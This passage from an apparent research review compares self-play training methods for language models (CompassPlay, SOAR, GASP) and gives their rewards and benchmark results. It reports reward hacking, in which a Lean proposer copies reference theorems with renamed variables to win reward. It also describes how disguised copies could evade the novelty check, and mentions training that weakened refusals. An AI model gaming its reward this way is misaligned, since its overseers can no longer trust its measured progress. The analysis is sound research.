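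Two systems from June 2026 had already used related rewards. The validation-based reward in *Socratic-SWE* is also a cosine, but between policy gradients. *INFUSER* (2026) has a proposer write questions from documents and rewards it using an influence score for each question that accounts for the optimizer. One early question referred to an "equation (14.2)" without including it, and had a wrong answer. After 90 rounds, a question from the same document included the equations it needed and had a correct answer. This is only one example, but it suggests a progress reward can favour well-posed questions without a separate check.

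### Coding tasks that improve mathematics

The main CompassPlay experiment uses Absolute Zero's system, with one set of weights for both roles, and changes only the proposer's reward. The reference is 32 problems with solutions from MATH's training set, which the proposer never sees and the solver never trains on. The proposer still writes Python puzzles, but gets a higher reward for those whose solutions move the weights in a direction that also helps with the mathematics problems. A puzzle qualifies for this reward only if the solver solves it in some but not all of its eight attempts. Otherwise the proposer receives a fixed penalty.

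| Version | Runs | Coding accuracy (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver reward only | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward for the proposer | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| CompassPlay reward for the proposer | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across three random seeds. CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. The coding gain is more than three times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error and could be due to chance. Most of the coding gain comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

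The solver-only run matched the difficulty reward on mathematics and trailed it on coding. CompassPlay beat the solver-only run by 3.4 points on coding and 2.3 on mathematics, but with only one such run, we can't tell how much solver-only results vary.

The paper calls the mathematics benchmarks "out-of-domain" because every training task is a coding task, but the reward points towards mathematics, and one of the five benchmarks consists of other MATH problems. Repeating the experiment with a reference set of, say, history questions would show whether the direction matters or any outside reference helps.

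CompassPlay also takes longer per step because it computes the extra gradients. A run of 200 steps used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When each had used 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

The team also rebuilt SOAR for this setting and ran it once. After 109 GPU-hours it scored 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, worse than the untrained model. This is weak evidence against SOAR, because the run lasted only 20 rounds, fewer than the original took to reach its first promotion in the published example, and the team had to change several parts of the method to fit a system designed for a single model. The run does show that SOAR's reward provides little information, since the 256 proposals in each round received only two to four distinct reward values.

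### Copying the reference theorem

In a second experiment, CompassPlay used Lean and the 3,323 target theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play, with separate weights for the proposer and solver. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. There was no outside set of solutions, so the reference gradient came from the solver's own proof of the first theorem.

The proposer could now earn a high reward by copying. For example, if it sees the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it could write the same theorem with y in place of x. Nearly the same proof works for both, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and the cosine is close to 1. The copy can also pass the difficulty filter if the solver doesn't prove the theorem every time.

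The team measured copying by dividing the number of distinct symbols and words that the two theorems shared by the number that appeared in either, and counted a result above 0.8 as a copy. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were copies, compared with less than 1% under the difficulty reward. In a separate check at round 39, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from the names of the theorem and its variables.

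The reward was accurate in these cases, because practising a theorem again does lower the loss on it. The choice of reference was at fault, because the solver had already proved the theorem and gained little by returning to it.

The team's remedy was to multiply the cosine by one minus the overlap, so that an exact copy earns nothing. The copy rate then stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. Averaged over rounds 15 to 115, the number of targets solved compared with the difficulty reward was:

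| Proposer's reward | Copies at round 115 | Extra targets solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the gradient reward did more than guard against repetition. However, the differences are small, and each method was run only once. After 150 rounds, the solver had solved 2,031 targets with the cosine and novelty reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The paper's main result is that CompassPlay reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. New solutions come slowly late in a run, so a lead of a few targets can save a lot of time.

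A proposer could also try to satisfy the novelty rule by adding irrelevant symbols to a copy. The audit found few near-copies after standardizing the names, but it would miss a thoroughly disguised one.

A proposer can also copy without a gradient reward. In early tests of SOAR, the proposer often copied example questions when its prompt included them, which is one reason Sundaram and colleagues left them out. SOAR and the coding version of CompassPlay keep the reference problems out of the prompt, which prevents direct copying but also leaves the proposer without a description of what it should teach.

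### GASP: showing the proposer a hard target

GASP, which Jana and colleagues released in March 2026, takes the opposite approach. It shows the proposer hard coding problems and rewards it for difficulty. The team started with 601 competition problems and kept 146 that a 7B model had never solved, even after several runs of ordinary reinforcement learning. These are the "goalposts". The proposer works towards one in two stages:

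1. It sees the goalpost and writes an easier problem, called a lemma. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.
2. It sees only the lemma and writes a harder version, called a lift. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds one time in ten.

In one example, the goalpost is to find how far a man in iron armour can move through a grid of magnets that hold him in place. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the lift allows diagonal connections. Hiding the goalpost in the second stage keeps the proposer from copying its surface features, and a filter rejects problems too similar to earlier ones. The proposer still often borrowed the goalpost's story instead of its underlying idea, or made a problem harder just by adding constraints.

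GASP solved 33.7% of 216 newer problems at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero's published model and 33.1% for ordinary training on real problems. The 2.5-point lead over Absolute Zero is probably somewhat inflated, because Jana and colleagues used the same 216 problems to choose the best version from each GASP run. They had only one version of Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues had chosen for its results across several benchmarks.

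GASP also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once across three runs, though later versions of the model often failed on goalposts that earlier ones had solved. Absolute Zero and ordinary reinforcement learning solved none, but this comparison means little because the team had chosen goalposts that those methods failed to solve. Comparing versions of GASP is more useful. A version with a single stage of medium difficulty also solved 11, while one that asked only for hard problems solved 2. Medium problems therefore seem to have made the goalposts reachable, although the two-stage version did better on the new problems.

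SOAR would reward the proposer directly for progress on the goalposts. Jana and colleagues avoided this because such a reward is rare and noisy when the targets are extremely hard, and requires training the solver repeatedly.

### Who decides what counts as progress

SOAR's proposer is strongly cooperative, because it earns reward only when training on its questions improves the solver, and it earns nothing from the solver's failures on them. CompassPlay's proposer is also cooperative, but it needs the solver to fail sometimes, because a task the solver always gets right earns no alignment reward. GASP's proposer is still in conflict with the solver, because once the solver succeeds on more than half of its attempts at a lemma, or more than a tenth of its attempts at a lift, each further success lowers the proposer's reward.

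Even SOAR rewards its proposer only for helping the solver in the short term. The reward depends on how much the solver improves in ten training steps, so a set of questions that would take a hundred steps to help may earn nothing.

The cooperation also extends only to the reference tasks, which people mostly choose. Sundaram and colleagues chose competition problems that the model couldn't solve, the CompassPlay team chose 32 mathematics problems with written solutions, and Jana and colleagues chose programming problems. Lean self-play with CompassPlay uses the solver's own proofs as references, but Bailey and colleagues selected the theorems. The rewards don't encourage the proposer to preserve abilities that the reference tasks don't exercise. If training made the solver less likely to refuse harmful requests, as happened with Absolute Zero, none of these rewards would fall. Researchers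 could add examples of appropriate refusals to the reference set, but these experiments used only mathematics and code.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models of 4 to 27 billion parameters by rewarding them for what a simulated student had learned. It concluded that this is the right aim for a tutor but insufficient on its own, because the measure of learning determines whether the tutor gets more reward for teaching the student or for just giving the answer. The simulated student was a frozen language model, so a tutor could also become good at correcting that model's particular mistakes without getting better at teaching anyone else.
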